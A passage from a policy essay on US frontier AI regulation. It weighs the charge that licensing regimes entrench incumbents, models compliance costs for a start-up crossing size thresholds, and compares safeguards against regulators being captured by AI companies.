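Sacks, who is also an investor, has made the charge more recently. In September 2026 he said that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In October he conceded that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St. When Amodei published his plan for federal legislation on 30 November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported. *Dario Amodei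 Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

Part of Amodei's plan would hurt Anthropic, which weakens Sacks's case. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, which would give its rivals time to catch up. The effect would depend on how officials defined "much stronger". If they compared each model with the best in the industry, only the leaders would have to wait. If they compared it with the developer's own previous model, a challenger that made a big leap would also have to wait, which would help the leaders stay ahead.

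Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but doubts this objection, noting that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. Ball worries more that universities, hospitals, lawyers, media companies and others whose income AI threatens could press a central regulator to protect them. Limiting the agency to catastrophic risks would also help with this problem, since a lawyers' association would struggle to argue that a model's skill at drafting contracts was such a risk.

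A licence requirement could exclude open-weight developers as well as raise their costs. There are real safety reasons to treat their models differently, but closed developers would also benefit from a ban because free models limit what they can charge. However, OpenAI and Google signed Nvidia's July letter against limits on open models, so self-interest alone doesn't explain closed developers' behaviour. A fair licensing test would examine an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, since anyone could remove them after release, and allow publication if the model still added little danger.

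### A start-up about to cross a threshold

Size thresholds, the usual reply to the barrier objection, spare small companies only while they stay small. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it tries to become a frontier developer. How much this matters depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the audits and evaluations.

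Under the July FRONTIER Act, a start-up that has spent $1.2 billion on AI and earned $40 million in revenue over three years would have no duties until it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would then have to publish a report on the model and report serious incidents. If it next signed a $15 million contract, its three-year revenue would pass $50 million and it would become a large developer, which must write a safety framework, file quarterly risk summaries and pay for an annual audit. It would not need a licensed private evaluator until its revenue passed $5 billion.

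If these duties cost $10 million a year, they would take up 2.5 per cent of what the start-up spends on AI, but less than 0.1 per cent for a developer that spends $12 billion. Relative to spending, the burden would be about 30 times heavier for the start-up, though it would probably not stop a company that had already raised more than a billion dollars.

Waiting for a licence would hurt the start-up much more. During a 90-day review it would spend about $100 million while earning nothing from its new model. An established developer with $8 billion in annual revenue would take in about $2 billion in that time from models already on sale. Investors who doubted that officials would approve the model might refuse to fund the start-up, and its founders might sell it to a larger rival.

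The barrier objection is therefore much stronger against the MONITOR Act's approval requirement than against reports and audits. A licensing agency could lower the barrier by moving a company's first frontier model to the front of the review queue and paying for the evaluation. It could also give new entrants a year to meet the paperwork requirements, while still testing the model before release. The agency could do all of this while holding start-ups to the same safety standard as established companies such as Google.

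### Safeguards against capture

| Safeguard | Route it narrows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating staff | Shared outlook | New staff must learn a company's systems |
| Cooling-off periods | Hopes of a job at a developer | Fewer people apply to the agency |
| Competitive pay | Shortage of talent, hopes of a better-paid job | Government can't offer shares in a developer |
| Published methods and decisions | Dependence on company information, industry-drafted standards | The best evidence may be secret |
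| State enforcement | Lobbying of a single regulator | States have fewer experts |
| Inspector-general review | Conflicts of interest and favouritism | It usually comes after the damage |

Rotating inspectors might be less useful in AI than it is at nuclear plants. A nuclear inspector who moves to another plant leaves most of the old contacts behind, whereas many AI researchers live in the same few cities and have friends at several companies. An agency supervising AI developers would also need staff from outside that circle, such as bank examiners and security auditors.

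Federal law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank for a year after leaving the government if they recently led its examination for at least two months. Congress could write a similar cooling-off rule for AI evaluators, but enforcing it could be difficult. An expert told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices often don't know enough about AI companies to judge conflicts of interest properly. Higher pay would make the rule easier to accept, though Khan points out that OpenAI's proposal for faster hiring would not close the pay gap.

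Publication is the main defence against standards that quietly favour industry. Khan accepts that developers must contribute their expertise, but wants the agency to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say. Changes to binding rules should also go through public comment. The government is currently moving away from this openness. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that in November CAISI was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

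State enforcement makes capture harder because a developer would have to win over several governments with different voters and politicians. The December bills keep this safeguard by leaving stronger state laws in place. The safeguard is incomplete because California collects a great deal of tax from the technology industry, and a state without its own testers might rely on the federal agency's findings.

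Inspectors general investigate federal departments from within and can read internal records and interview staff. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that a federal offshore-drilling inspector had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company. A similar review could compare how an AI agency treated different developers. But the president can fire inspectors general, and Trump fired more than a dozen in January 2025.

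None of these measures does much about lobbying of Congress or the White House. Officials could disclose their meetings with developers, but most experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough, and the Constitution limits what Congress can do about political spending.

### Would more distance help?

To reduce the risk of capture through close contact, Congress could keep officials in Washington and have them work mainly from companies' reports. Officials would form fewer friendships with company staff, but the agency would depend more on what companies chose to tell it. Wei and colleagues recommend monitoring partly so that officials can verify information from industry.

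If a developer has 30 serious incidents in a year and reports three, an agency that sees only the reports might conclude that the developer is doing well and inspect it less. An evaluator with access to the logs could find the other 27. To hide them, the developer would have to mislead or win over that evaluator, and anyone else who read the logs could still find them.

Examiners at the New York Fed had plenty of access to the banks and still deferred to them, so access isn't enough. But officials without access couldn't challenge a false report. It is better to grant access and plan for the staff time lost by rotating evaluators between developers. If an agency stationed six evaluators at each of ten developers and moved a third of them every year, 20 people would start at an unfamiliar company annually. If each needed three months to learn its systems, the agency would lose five years of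 staff time a year, or about 8 per cent of the total.
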